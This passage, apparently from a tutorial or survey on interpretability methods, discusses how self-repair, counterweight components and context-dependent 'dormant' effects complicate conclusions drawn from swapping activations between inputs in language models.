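The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions the researchers tested, and negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted to the results at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two values between them fairly well. This favours a steady response over a switch in these models, but the researchers had selected directions linked to words for truth and falsehood. Gong and colleagues describe their backup heads as dormant, but they compared only the intact and damaged models, and two points are too few to distinguish a switch from a steady response.

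Steady counterweights would consistently reduce a swap's effect. If a neuron contributes $2\lambda$ to a logit difference and a counterweight contributes $-0.8\lambda$, a swap that changes $\lambda$ by 2 changes the difference by 2.4 instead of 4. The smaller figure is the correct measure of the swap's effect on the output, because the counterweight is part of the model, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that the two inputs have similar states at the neuron. Holding later components at their normal values reveals the neuron's direct contribution, but creates another combination of activations that may never occur naturally.

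Self-repair also complicates random controls. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation in an image model depended on what the removed part had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance. If language models behave similarly, a real donor may change the output less than a random vector does, because later layers compensate only for the real donor.

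### Effects on other prompts and later tokens

A swap can also have an effect that the tested prompt doesn't reveal. Suppose two texts begin "Anna, a doctor, walked in." and "Anna, a lawyer, walked in." The next word may be much the same after either sentence, so swapping the states at the professions could have almost no effect on the model's prediction there. If both texts continue with "Anna's profession is", the same swap may change the answer. Testing only the prediction right after the first sentence would make the professions look interchangeable.

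Grant and colleagues call a change dormant if it has no effect in some contexts but alters the output in others. They extend the three-unit network with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. For the shifted B state that activates $u_3$, the network predicts A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. For natural states, it predicts C only when the number exceeds 1.25. Tests that use only low context values would therefore miss that the change lowers the threshold for C.

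The practical test is to follow both inputs with several questions that depend on different details, and to repeat the swap for each question. An experimenter can also let the model continue writing after the swap, since later tokens can attend to the altered state. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes such an experiment with a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt. The experiment swaps the last token's state at a chosen step, in both directions, and the model then generates the rest of each response.

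A longer continuation tests only the details that happen to appear in it. Targeted questions can test other details, but the experimenter has to think of the relevant questions. Grant and colleagues note that checking every possible context is infeasible. An experimenter can therefore show that two states were interchangeable on the prompts and continuations tested, but cannot rule out a difference on others.
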